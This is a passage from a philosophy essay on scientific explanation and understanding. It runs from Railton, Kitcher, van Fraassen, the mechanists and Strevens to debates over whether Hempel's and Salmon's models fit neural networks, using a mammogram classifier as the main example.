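Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, gave the clearest account of completeness as an ideal. He distinguished the "ideal explanatory text" for an event from the "explanatory information" that people actually exchange. The ideal text covers every link in the causal network that ends in the event. It describes all the mechanisms and derives all the laws from deeper theory, at every level from the everyday to the subatomic.

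The text for our applicant's refusal would contain the arithmetic in each unit and the behaviour of every current in the chip. It would also explain why chips work, how the network got its sixteen numbers, why the bank used it, and why the applicant gave those three answers. Hempel would have treated many of these as separate explanations, but Railton put them all into one text.

He knew that nobody would ever write such a thing. He argues, in passages that Salmon quotes, that scientists aim to be able, in principle, to produce any part of it. The work is divided among many people. A chemist may not care where her reagents originally came from, but a cosmologist may. If there is a part that we could not fill in even in principle, we don't completely understand the event.

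On this view, an ordinary explanation succeeds if it gives accurate information about some part of the ideal text. "Both *b* and *c* were 1, and *a* was 0" does this for the refusal. The rule "approve if *a*, and otherwise refuse" may be clear, but it gives false information. Salmon thought this view could settle much of the long dispute between people who wanted explanations to be objective and people who emphasized the audience. The facts determine what is in the text, while a person's interests and background determine which part she needs and how much detail she can take in.

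I would say this settles less than Salmon hoped.

The ideal text also includes the fact that the computer had power, but this doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the network refused her and not somebody else. Railton's distinction separates information from misinformation, but it doesn't identify which information is useful. With a large network, choosing the useful part may take most of the effort.

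### Fewer assumptions

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher looked for understanding in the organization of knowledge as a whole. In 1974 Friedman proposed that science increases our understanding when it reduces the number of independent assumptions we need to account for natural regularities. He wanted to explain laws, such as Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, something Hempel and Oppenheim had admitted they couldn't do. His proposal also makes understanding objective, because the number of assumptions a body of science needs doesn't depend on whether a particular reader finds it enlightening.

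These assumptions are hard to count. Salmon divides Newton's law of gravitation, which looks like a single assumption, into three laws: one for pairs of astronomical bodies, one for pairs with only one such body, and one for pairs with none. Separate evidence supports each law: the planets for the first, falling apples for the second, and Henry Cavendish's torsion balance experiment for the third. Almost any general law can be split like this. The short rule for the small network could likewise count as one assumption, as two (for *a* = 1 and *a* = 0), or as eight.

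Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them. He thought science explains by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also limit what can go in the blanks, since otherwise one trivial pattern could produce any conclusion. An argument is an explanation if its pattern belongs to the set that best unifies what scientists accept at the time. So this kind of understanding doesn't vary from reader to reader, but depends on the state of knowledge.

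Kitcher's theory rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow, and it does so without mentioning causes. We already explain the sizes of things, including flagpoles, mountains and animals, by how they originated and what has happened to them since. If we added a pattern that derives sizes from shadows, we would have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we used the shadow pattern instead, we would lose conclusions, because many objects have no suitable shadow. Kitcher believed that our judgments about causes come from our efforts to unify.

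The planets are a harder case for Kitcher. Newton's laws let us derive their future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of information, so they seem equally unified. Yet we ordinarily say that the present explains the future. Kitcher couldn't reply that fundamental physics has no such direction, because he claimed to recover our ordinary judgments. Weber and colleagues make the same complaint about him as about Hempel, since he gave no evidence that scientists seek unification.

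Unification also differs from ease of reading. "Multiply the inputs by the weights, add the bias, and replace a negative result with zero" is a single strict pattern that applies to every hidden unit in a network like ours or a much larger one. A derivation that repeats it a billion times adds no new patterns, but no person could follow it.

### Why this rather than that?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that explanation is a relation among a theory, a fact and the context in which somebody asks a question, not just between the first two. An explanation answers a why-question, and people can use the same words to ask different why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam, and not Eve, ate it, why he ate it instead of throwing it away, or why he ate the apple and not a pear.

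Van Fraassen analysed a why-question into three parts:

- **The topic:** the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- **The contrast class:** the topic together with the alternatives that didn't happen.
- **The relevance relation:** the kind of connection the questioner wants, such as cause or purpose.

This helps with our applicant, who has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. If we ask why the network refused her but approved someone with 1, 1 and 1, the answer is that her *a* was 0. If we ask why it refused her but approved someone with 0, 1 and 0, the answer is that her *c* was 1. Her *a* can't answer the second question, because both applicants had the same value. "Because *a* was 0" failed Hempel's conditions as an explanation of the refusal, but it correctly answers the first question.

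A defender of Hempel or Salmon can accept all this. What people ask depends on their interests, but once the contrast is fixed, the network's behaviour determines which answer is right. Van Fraassen seems to have wanted the stronger claim that context also helps determine whether an answer explains a fully specified fact.

He supported this with a story about a tower that casts a long shadow over a terrace. The height of the tower explains the length of the shadow, as usual. But the owner had murdered a servant girl on the terrace, and he built the tower so that its shadow would cover the spot at a certain time of day. In this context, van Fraassen suggests, the shadow explains the height. Salmon replied that the owner's earlier desire for such a shadow explains the height. I find this convincing, because the desire would explain why he built the tower that high even if clouds had hidden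 the sun ever since.

Kitcher and Salmon raised a more general objection in 1987. Van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, and the relation is "astral influence". An astrologer answers with the correct positions of the planets at Kennedy's birth, which according to astrological theory made death on that day certain. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favors the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer does better. The astrologer's answer scores as high as possible on all three. Kitcher and Salmon proved that, with a suitable relation, any true statement can be an indispensable part of an explanation of any fact.

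Van Fraassen could reply that a scientific explanation must use relations that current science accepts, and science doesn't accept astral influence. He said similar things himself. But then his account helps little when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

Requiring the answer to favor the topic also creates a problem. Anyone who asks why Kennedy died that day already knows that he did, so the probability for them is 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore has the questioner set some knowledge aside. Deciding how much to set aside brings back Hempel's difficulty with statistical explanations, whose success depended on what people knew.

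Peter Achinstein also put the audience at the centre. In his view, a person explains something by speaking with the intention of making it understandable. He judged an explanation separately on whether it is correct and whether it is good, because a correct explanation may be too difficult for its listeners or of no interest to them. Salmon objected that Achinstein never says what makes an explanation correct. If Nero fiddled because he was happy, his happiness must be connected to the fiddling in some way that Caesar's assassination is not.

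### A balloon on a plane

Salmon tells of a friend who was on a plane waiting for takeoff and saw a boy with a helium balloon on a string. The friend predicted that the balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. The boy expected it to move back, and a flight attendant bet a miniature bottle of Scotch that the friend was wrong, but the balloon moved forward.

One explanation is that the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air as the plane accelerates, making it denser at the back than at the front. The balloon has less inertia than the air it displaces, so it moves towards the thinner air. The other explanation uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is physically equivalent to a gravitational field. A helium balloon rises against gravity, so in an accelerating plane it moves forward.

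Hempel could accept both explanations of the balloon's forward movement, provided that each derives it from true laws. Under the S-R model, one would sort loose objects in aircraft cabins by whether the plane is accelerating and whether they are lighter than the air around them, and stop when no other factor changed their chance of moving forward. One would not need to mention the pressure or Einstein's principle. Under the causal-mechanical model, the explanation about the wall and the air is better, because it traces the pushes that moved the balloon. Friedman and Kitcher would prefer Einstein's principle, which covers both falling apples and accelerating planes. For Railton, each explanation gives part of the ideal text, and the better one in practice supplies what the listener is missing.

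Van Fraassen would first need to know what the boy was asking. If the boy wants to know why the balloon moved forward and not back, as he would have done, the answer is that the balloon is lighter than the air it displaces. If he wants to know why it moved just then, the answer is that the plane accelerated. Salmon considered both longer explanations legitimate and neither better in itself, though he thought Einstein's principle far too sophisticated for the boy or the other passengers.

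## 2000 to 2020: how much detail, and what counts as understanding

By 2000 many philosophers of science had turned from examples like the flagpole to studying how biologists explain things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they worked through detailed cases from twentieth-century biology and looked at the standards scientists follow. Biologists usually explain what something does by finding its parts and working out what each contributes, and they seldom cite laws.

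### Taking a nerve cell apart

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. For example, a nerve cell sends a signal as a brief jump in voltage. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, and positively charged sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage further. Then these channels close, potassium ions flow out through others, and the voltage falls again. An explanation of the signal describes the channels and ions, what they do, and how their arrangement in space and time produces the jump.

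Salmon had also wanted explanations to trace causes, but the new mechanists paid more attention to how parts fit together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes explaining how a capacity works from explaining how it developed. "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" is a question about the history of our ability to remember particular events. Explaining how an adult's brain remembers them means describing a working mechanism.

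Mechanists hold that a model can predict accurately without explaining. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that closely predicted the nerve signal in a squid. They had fitted the equations to measured currents, and they warned that the good fit was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Craver argued that the equations by themselves described the signal without explaining it, and that biologists could explain it only after they learned about the ion channels. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) calls the extreme case a "global model", a single principle that states which outputs follow from which inputs. Mechanists don't accept such a model as an explanation because it treats the system as a black box.

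Craver also proposed two experiments to tell whether a part belongs to a mechanism. In one, researchers change the part and see whether the whole behaves differently. In the other, they engage the whole in a task and see whether the part's activity changes. A rat with a damaged hippocampus gets lost in a maze, and cells in a healthy rat's hippocampus become active as it runs through the maze, so the hippocampus belongs to the mechanism of finding one's way. Critics complained that this test confuses being a part of something with causing it. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich reply that the experiments are only evidence. In their view, a part is relevant because it lies on the causal path between what goes into the whole and what comes out.

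Franklin-Hall doubts that mechanists have said enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. Mechanists want a model to describe the right parts at the right level, but she argues that even their most developed proposals don't determine which parts and level are right.

### Is the explanation in the world or on the page?

People say that a lecturer explains the nerve signal, that a diagram explains it, and that the flow of ions explains it. Craver, in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, takes the last of these as basic. In his view, the ions and channels are the explanation, and a diagram conveys explanatory information only if it describes them. He thinks a theory of explanation must distinguish explaining from other achievements, such as predicting or measuring, and must tell us when an explanation succeeds or fails. He argues that it can do neither without a view about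 which structures in the world explain things.

Cory Wright objected that this view is a poor basis for judging when explanations succeed. Craver had written in 2007 that explanations in his sense are neither right nor wrong and neither good nor bad: "They just are." A theory of when explanations succeed must then be about descriptions, because only a description can get something wrong. Craver can answer that we judge descriptions by whether they match the ions and channels, and that this is all he needs. I think that answer works, though he has to concede that we are judging the description.

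Phyllis Illari argued that each side was defending half of what scientists demand. A good mechanistic explanation has to describe the actual causes and do so in a way people can use. Calling one of these demands more fundamental doesn't help anyone meet either.

Alisa Bokulich wanted to give up Craver's view altogether. In *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), she argues that explaining is something people do with representations. Even what they explain is, in the first instance, a particular representation of the phenomenon, which they have chosen within a research programme. Her interest comes partly from physics, where researchers explain certain patterns in the light that highly excited atoms absorb by tracing the orbits of electrons around the nucleus, although according to quantum theory electrons have no such orbits. If an explanation consists of things that exist in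 the world, these orbits can't be part of it.

The dispute matters less than it seems to. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski find it strange to say that causes explain by themselves, and they suspect that the question is mostly about grammar. They are still realists, who hold that what depends on what is a fact about the world, regardless of what anyone thinks.

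### All the relevant details, and only those

Critics accused the mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better, but Craver denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he pointed out in correspondence that he had long acknowledged how unwieldy an "ideally complete" explanation would be, and that scientists often leave details out for good practical reasons.

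In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan gave a fuller reply. Like van Fraassen, they framed what is to be explained as a contrast, namely why P happened rather than P′. They then defined "Salmon-completeness", named after Wesley Salmon. The Salmon-complete mechanism for a contrast consists of all and only the factors relevant to the difference between P and P′. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of these factors explains more than another model of the same contrast, but adding irrelevant factors doesn't improve it.

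A gas in a cylinder shows how little this may require. If a piston slowly compresses the gas to half its volume at constant temperature, the pressure doubles. To explain why it doubled rather than stayed the same, we only need to say that the volume halved, that the number of molecules and their average energy didn't change, and that molecules press on a wall by hitting it. As with the expanding gas described earlier, the path of each molecule is irrelevant. But to explain why one molecule hit the piston at this spot rather than a centimetre to the left, we need its path and every collision that changed it. A complete explanation of the same gas therefore takes a few lines for the first contrast and would be impossibly long for the second.

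The definition doesn't settle how far down an explanation must go. Molecules bounce off the piston because the electrons in both repel one another. If facts about electrons are relevant to the pressure, facts about whatever electrons depend on may be too, and the demand for detail returns, this time for detail at lower and lower levels. One could reply that the pressure would also have doubled in a gas with quite different molecules, so their inner structure doesn't matter to this contrast, but that reply needs a rule for removing what doesn't matter.

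Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008) gives a procedure for deciding which details belong in an explanation. He starts with a description of causes from which the event being explained follows, then removes one statement at a time. If the event still follows from the rest, the statement made no difference and stays out. He then makes the remaining statements as general as he can while the event still follows from them. Suppose a ten-kilogram cannonball breaks a window. The gravity of Mars pulled on the ball very slightly, so it was one of the causal influences, but the explanation leaves it out because the window would have broken without it. The explanation also leaves out the exact mass, since any ball above a certain mass would have broken the window at that speed. The final explanation is that someone threw a heavy enough ball fast enough at something as fragile as glass.

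Railton's ideal text would have included Mars. For Strevens, mentioning Mars makes an explanation worse as well as longer, because it presents something that made no difference as part of the reason. His view is also supported by the fact that a statement that is vaguer about the ball can give more information about the window. "Any ball over one kilogram breaks this window at this speed" implies that a ten-kilogram ball breaks it, but the claim about ten kilograms doesn't imply the general one.

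A description can imply that a window broke and still be too vague to explain why. An example is "Somebody threw a cannonball, or there was a gas explosion", if either would have broken the window. Strevens rules out such descriptions by requiring the description to cover a single kind of causal process.

I think he and the mechanists are closer than the debate suggests. Craver and Kaplan grant that abstract models have virtues, such as being easier to use and fitting more systems, but don't count these as explanatory. Yet when they explain why a window broke rather than stayed whole, they too can leave out the exact mass of the object that hit it. Both sides leave out details because of how windows and gases work, not to make the explanation easier for the reader. If a million factors each make a difference to an event, the best explanation by either standard includes all of them.

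Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, thinks scientists often lose sight of relevance in practice and suppose that every new fact about an event's causal history improves our understanding of it. He calls this "explanatory fishing", in which researchers assume that a finding must explain something but never say what. Because the work was hard, they like to feel that it has added to their understanding.

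### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout, whose charge against Hempel came up earlier, criticized reliance on that feeling in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He argued that people treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good one. He traced this sense in part to two biases that psychologists had already documented. Overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants, and hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it.

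Hindsight bias and overconfidence could produce a false sense of insight. Someone who hears an explanation usually knows the outcome already, so the outcome seems inevitable, and she may credit the explanation with having shown this. If she is also overconfident, she stops checking. Trout added that many people in the history of science felt they understood something through a theory that was false. He concluded that the feeling is a good sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate.

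Ylikoski takes Trout to be giving up the notion of understanding, but Mark Newman, in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, takes him to treat understanding as an objective property of a person, which shows in what she can do. Trout's later article *The psychology of scientific explanation* supports Newman's reading, since it warns against mistaking the feeling of understanding for "genuine understanding", and so presumably allows that genuine understanding exists.

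Ylikoski objected that Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations. Trout relied instead on a general tendency to overconfidence, which other psychologists had begun to dispute on methodological grounds.

### Writing down how a zipper works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published more direct evidence in the same year, in the study with zippers and can openers described earlier. After writing their explanations, participants also answered a question that experts consider central to how the item works, and then read a short expert explanation. After each of these steps, they again rated how much they had known at the start.

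Ylikoski reports that participants' ratings kept dropping, and that they were often shocked by their own ignorance. Warning people about the test made the drop smaller but didn't remove it, according to the original paper as quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. When a device is in front of us, we can see much of how it works, and we mistake what we see for knowledge we already had. We also confuse levels of explanation, so someone who knows that the brakes slow the car may feel that she understands brakes without knowing what the brake lines and pads do. Explanations have no obvious end point, so it's harder to test whether we can explain something than whether we can name the capital of Peru. And we rarely have to explain how things work, so we have little record of our failures.

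Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, repeated the experiment with 48 children each from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders lowered their ratings of their own understanding after they tried to explain devices, but not after they described procedures. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that experts also overestimate their understanding.

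Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, objected that participants may have misread the first question. "How does this work?" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves behave. If people first rated how well they could use a zipper and later how well they knew its mechanism, their ratings would fall without any illusion. The comparison with capital cities doesn't rule this out, because "Do you know the capital of Peru?" has only one reading. But participants saw examples of deep and shallow understanding before they rated anything, which should have made the question clear to most of them. I think the illusion is real, but its exact size is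 uncertain.

Wilson and Marsh, in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, asked why writing an explanation leads people to correct their estimates of their own knowledge. Participants rated the explanations they had just written, and how complete they found them helped to account for the change in their self-assessments. So people have some ability to notice gaps in an explanation once they have written it down.

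It is less clear whether scientists suffer from the illusion. Ylikoski's hypothesis is that they probably do, because they use the same minds as everyone else and have no expert explanation to check their own against. They also rely heavily on the word of colleagues, who have reasons to exaggerate what they know. A scientist may even mistake mastering a difficult theory for understanding what the theory is about. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, agrees that scientists may not differ much from laypeople, and thinks science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

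Every explanation leaves something out, but Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that this does not make all understanding illusory. Scientists have an illusion of understanding only if they think they understand more than they do. If they treat their explanations as provisional and try to refute them, they know that their understanding is incomplete.

### Seeing what a gas will do

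In response to Trout, Henk de Regt agreed that a feeling of understanding proves nothing, but defended a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters to knowledge. His argument starts from Hempel's own model. A student may know every law of mechanics and all the facts of a problem and still be unable to solve it, because the laws don't specify which of them to combine or what to neglect. Building an explanation also takes skill in using the theory, which more facts can't replace.

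In 2005, de Regt and Dennis Dieks turned this into a criterion. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. They understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it that also meets the usual logical and empirical requirements. De Regt and Dieks's main example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. With this theory, a physicist can see without exact calculations that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise.

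The criterion depends on context because scientists' skills vary with context. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz thought it unintelligible that the sun should pull on the earth across empty space. Later physicists, who had learned to calculate with Newton's law from early on, found it easy to think with.

De Regt's argument shows that scientists need understanding to find explanations, but not that understanding makes an explanation good. Hempel could have granted that discovering proofs takes talent and still have said that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it.

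The calculation is also sometimes necessary. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* flies back and forth at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. It hits the right-hand wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds and gives it a momentum of 2*mv* each time, so its average push is 2*mv* divided by 2*L*/*v*, which is *mv*²/*L*. Halving *L* therefore doubles the push and the pressure. Intuition would have given the right direction here. But replacing the gas with the same number of heavier molecules at the same temperature leaves the pressure unchanged, because the heavier molecules move more slowly and the temperature fixes the average of *mv*². A person who relies on the picture alone could easily and confidently expect the pressure to rise, because heavier molecules hit harder.

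### Understanding as getting the what-ifs right

Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski defined understanding as the ability to infer correctly what would happen if things were different. The more of these what-if questions a person can answer, and the more precisely, the more she understands, so understanding comes in degrees. It also has to be true to the facts, which philosophers call being "factive", because a wrong answer doesn't count.

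On this view, we judge whether a student understands an engine by what she can do, since understanding isn't an experience or a special state of mind. Ylikoski lists three abilities we look for: controlling or repairing the engine, predicting what it will do, and explaining it to others. A mechanic can have the first two without the third, but science requires all three because scientists have to state what they know.

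What-if questions also show that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse. If the pole were 12 metres high and the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow would be 12 metres long. But if somebody waited until evening for the shadow to lengthen, the pole wouldn't grow. A person who thinks the shadow explains the pole's height will get the second question wrong.

Counting correct answers is complicated, however. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski admit that some questions matter more than others, for theoretical or practical reasons, and that people should concentrate on those. Ylikoski also points out that "explanatory power" can mean several things, including ease of use, accuracy, precision and continuing to hold when background conditions change. An explanation can gain one of these by giving up another. So two people who agree on every answer may still disagree about who understands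 more.

Kareem Khalifa gave a more traditional account in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017). He thinks that understanding why something happened means knowing its explanation, and that it requires no special ability beyond that. In his view, one person understands better than another if she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, or if her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. Scientific knowledge here involves comparing an explanation with its rivals. This account connects the two standards, because the completeness of what a person knows becomes a measure of her comprehension.

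A well-known example from Duncan Pritchard challenges this view. A father tells his small son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why it burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard denies that he understands. Khalifa can say that the boy understands a little, which seems fair to me. The boy can tell you that the house would probably still be there if the wiring had been sound, but not whether switching off the power would have helped.

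### Theories that are false and still help

If understanding has to be true, much of science may not count as understanding. The calculation above, for example, assumed that molecules never collide, but in the air around us each one collides with others billions of times a second.

Catherine Elgin concludes in *True Enough* (2017) that understanding doesn't require truth and can rest on false assumptions of a kind she calls "felicitous falsehoods". For example, no gas consists of points that exert no forces on one another, but the model of such a gas shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, and real gases share this feature closely enough. Angela Potochnik draws at least as strong a conclusion in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), that science aims at understanding rather than truth. She finds that idealizations are used throughout science and that scientists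 make little effort to remove them. Biologists, for instance, model evolution in infinitely large populations in order to set chance aside.

Strevens has a reply that preserves the requirement that explanations be true. Collisions between molecules make no difference to the rule that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure. In his view, assuming that there are no collisions is a vivid way of making the true statement that they don't matter. This works well for the gas, but Potochnik objects that scientists also idealize away factors that do matter. In a small population, chance can decide which variant survives, and a biologist who assumes an infinite population to see the pattern that selection produces has ignored something that made a difference. Strevens could answer that the model then explains the pattern and not what happened in this population, but biologists do apply such models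 to real populations.

Khalifa would look for the truth in what the scientist believes. A physicist who uses the ideal gas model knows that molecules have a size. She assumes they are points without believing it, and what she comes to believe about the gas is at least roughly true. If she did believe molecules were points, we would say she had misunderstood something.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue similarly about the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. The model is a checkerboard with households of two colours and some empty squares. A household moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours share its colour. Every household will accept being in the minority, up to a point, yet large areas of a single colour usually form, because each move can leave another household with too few neighbours of its own colour. From this we can infer that real cities could become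 segregated even if nobody wanted to live only among their own kind. Cities aren't checkerboards and people don't follow this rule, but only such inferences have to be correct, not every assumption behind them. Finding out whether Chicago became segregated this way requires evidence from the city itself.

I find this the most useful way to settle the argument over truth, because it also lets us identify what is wrong with a bad falsehood. De Regt has argued that even phlogiston theory gave chemists some genuine understanding. In that theory, charcoal is rich in phlogiston and turns ore into metal by giving it some. A chemist who believed this would correctly expect heating ore with charcoal to yield metal. But she would also expect a metal to get lighter when it burns, because it loses phlogiston, when in fact it gets heavier. She understood part of the matter, and we can say which part without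 deciding whether the theory as a whole provides understanding.

### What is left of Hempel's objection

Hempel kept comprehension out of the logic of explanation because it varies from person to person. His objection applies even more strongly to the feeling of understanding now than when he made it, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost that feeling within the hour when asked to write an explanation down.

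The objection is much weaker against the ability to answer what-if questions. People differ in this ability too, but whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gives it. Two examiners can set the same questions and compare the marks, which is the sort of public check that Hempel wanted for scientific evidence. We can question his man with the television under the thermostat without considering whether he is satisfied. He knows what would happen if he moved the television across the room, but not if he swapped the wires in the thermostat, so he understands why the house is cold but not how the thermostat works. Hu rescued Hempel's account by imagining ideal scientists who can apply a theory to new cases, but we can also test how well real people do this.

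Hempel could still say that this measures teaching. An account of ion channels may enable a physiologist to answer fifty questions and a schoolchild to answer none, but the ions it describes are the same for both. That seems right to me about the account's correctness, but it doesn't give the child, or anyone else who needs to use an explanation, a reason to be satisfied with one they can't use.

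Those who treat understanding as an ability also disagree about whose ability counts. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski include what people can do with paper, models and computers, and they locate scientific understanding in a community more than in any single mind. De Regt wants scientists to see the consequences without exact calculation. Suppose a physicist has a simulation that follows every molecule in the cylinder. She can find out how almost any change would affect the pressure by running the simulation with that change. If the simulation counts as part of her ability, she understands the gas very well, even if she could not have guessed any of the results beforehand.

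## 2019 to 2026: do Hempel's and Salmon's accounts fit neural networks?

The physicist with the simulation is in much the same position as a company that owns a large neural network. The company can run the network on any input and still have no idea why it produced a particular output. By the late 2010s, many researchers expected to lose some explainability as accuracy improved, because hard problems seemed to need complex networks, which seemed harder to explain.

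If more accurate systems are harder to explain, and doctors should trust only systems somebody can explain, then greater accuracy makes it harder to judge whether to trust a diagnostic system, even though accuracy should count in its favour. Some researchers therefore preferred simpler models, while others tried to find better ways of explaining complex ones. Others denied there was a problem, either because human experts' decisions are hard to explain too or because a simple model sometimes does just as well.

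### Páez gives up on explanation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez proposed that researchers aim at understanding instead. He kept the word "explanation" for what Hempel, Salmon and their successors meant by it. He argued that the word no longer means much if it covers anything that helps people understand a model.

Páez's main reason was that Hempel and Salmon both required explanations to be true. To give a true explanation, we need access to a system's inner workings or to all the factors that affect its behaviour, and Páez thought opaque models prevent this access. Even with the training data and all the weights, he wrote, we can't trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it. He added that developers introduce randomness when they select data and when they train and evaluate a network.

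The randomness matters if we ask why training produced these weights and not others, but much less if we ask why the finished network gave this output. Páez himself later wrote that a trained network doesn't behave randomly.

He also had a reason that doesn't depend on truth. We expect physics students to eventually learn the skills that the best explanations in physics require, but we don't expect a doctor or a parole officer who uses a network to become a computer scientist. An account that suits the network's developers may therefore never suit the people who work with it.

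Páez pointed out that scientists often reach understanding without stating an explanation. A mechanical model of the solar system can show someone why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even if she can't put it into words. A subway map is easier to use because it distorts distances, though it has to get the lines and stations right. For neural networks, he recommended surrogate models that follow the original as closely as possible, suit their users, and come with a clear statement of where they fail.

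He did not want people to settle for knowing which outputs usually go with which inputs. Someone who knows only this can't tell whether the pattern will hold when the network gets new kinds of data, or what went wrong when an unexpected decision harms somebody.

### Longer explanations are still explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply that neural networks already have explanations of the traditional kind. They defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. The more complex explanation may be a bad one, but on their view it is still an explanation.

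They argue for the thesis separately for each of four models of explanation. Hempel's deductive model sets no limit on the number of premises. Their example for this model is a steel ball that moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. A short derivation uses the law that magnets attract iron and similar metals. A longer one replaces this law with several detailed laws about magnetic force and motion, and adds the friction of the table and the starting distance. In general, if a law L and some observations E entail the result, and laws L1 to Ln together entail L, then L1 to Ln and E also entail the result.

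This reasoning counts some poor explanations as explanations. Erasmus and colleagues accept that if someone adds to a derivation of why salt dissolved that a witch had hexed the salt, the result is a worse explanation but still an explanation. If the law that all salt dissolves were replaced with the claim that only hexed salt does, the derivation would fail as an explanation because that claim is false.

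In Salmon's causal-mechanical model, an explanation describes causal processes and how they interact, and it can do so even if it is hard to follow. Noise-cancelling, for example, works because a sound wave meets an inverted copy of itself. A more detailed description of the waves would be harder to follow, but it would still describe the causes of the cancellation. The mechanists' account similarly allows a mechanism to have a million parts.

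Hempel's inductive-statistical model fits the thesis less well, because new facts can lower the probability of the outcome. Erasmus and colleagues say that this makes the explanation less successful, but for Hempel it is no longer an explanation if the probability becomes low. For example, penicillin no longer explains John Jones's recovery once we learn that his infection was resistant to it. The explanation fails here because of the resistance. Adding many more facts would not have ruined it if the probability had stayed high, so the thesis holds if we read it strictly as a claim about complexity.

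Erasmus and colleagues reject Craver's view that the causes themselves are the explanation, because people who ask for explainable AI want an account that somebody can give them. Craver's view would have led Erasmus and colleagues straight to their conclusion, since every existing network would then have an explanation.

### One mammogram network, four explanations

Their main example is an 18-layer network that researchers from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital developed to judge how dense breast tissue is on a mammogram. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The researchers trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. In the test, it agreed with expert radiologists on 77 per cent of images when choosing among four grades of density, and on 87 per cent when choosing only between dense and not dense. After the hospital put it into use, these figures rose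 to 90 and 94 per cent.

Suppose the network has classified one image as dense. A deductive explanation lists the network's design, all its weights, the value of each pixel, and the rule that the output is the class with the highest calculated probability. The classification follows by arithmetic, as the decision did for the refused applicant, but the calculation is far longer.

A causal-mechanical explanation traces the signals through the network from the image to the output. Erasmus and colleagues call the operations in each layer causal processes and the signals between units causal interactions. Salmon's terms suggest the reverse, since his processes travel and his interactions happen where processes meet, but this is easy to correct.

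A mechanist would describe the units and layers, what each does to its inputs, and how they are connected. She could also describe the circuits on the chip. Erasmus and colleagues stop at the units, and would go further down only if the classification depended on some feature of the hardware. They follow Machamer, Darden and Craver, who held that scientists end an explanation at whatever level their field treats as unproblematic.

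The statistical explanation instead concerns why the network is so accurate. Details of the training procedure are supposed to serve as statistical laws, and facts about the training images as the particular conditions. This is the weakest of the four explanations. Erasmus and colleagues don't state any such law, though they do describe all four as sketches, in Hempel's sense. Anyone with the network's files could fill in the derivation of a single verdict, but filling in the statistical sketch would require explaining why large networks perform well on new examples, which Räz reported as an open problem.

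### Turning an explanation into a more understandable one

A radiologist with a question about one image would learn little from a derivation with millions of numbers. Erasmus and colleagues agree, but conclude that complexity can make an explanation hard to understand without making it any less an explanation. De Regt, Strevens and Khalifa disagree about what understanding is, but all three say it requires both an explanation and something that depends on the person, such as skill in using a theory. People can therefore have an explanation they don't understand.

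Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways, and the sixteen-number network illustrates most of them.

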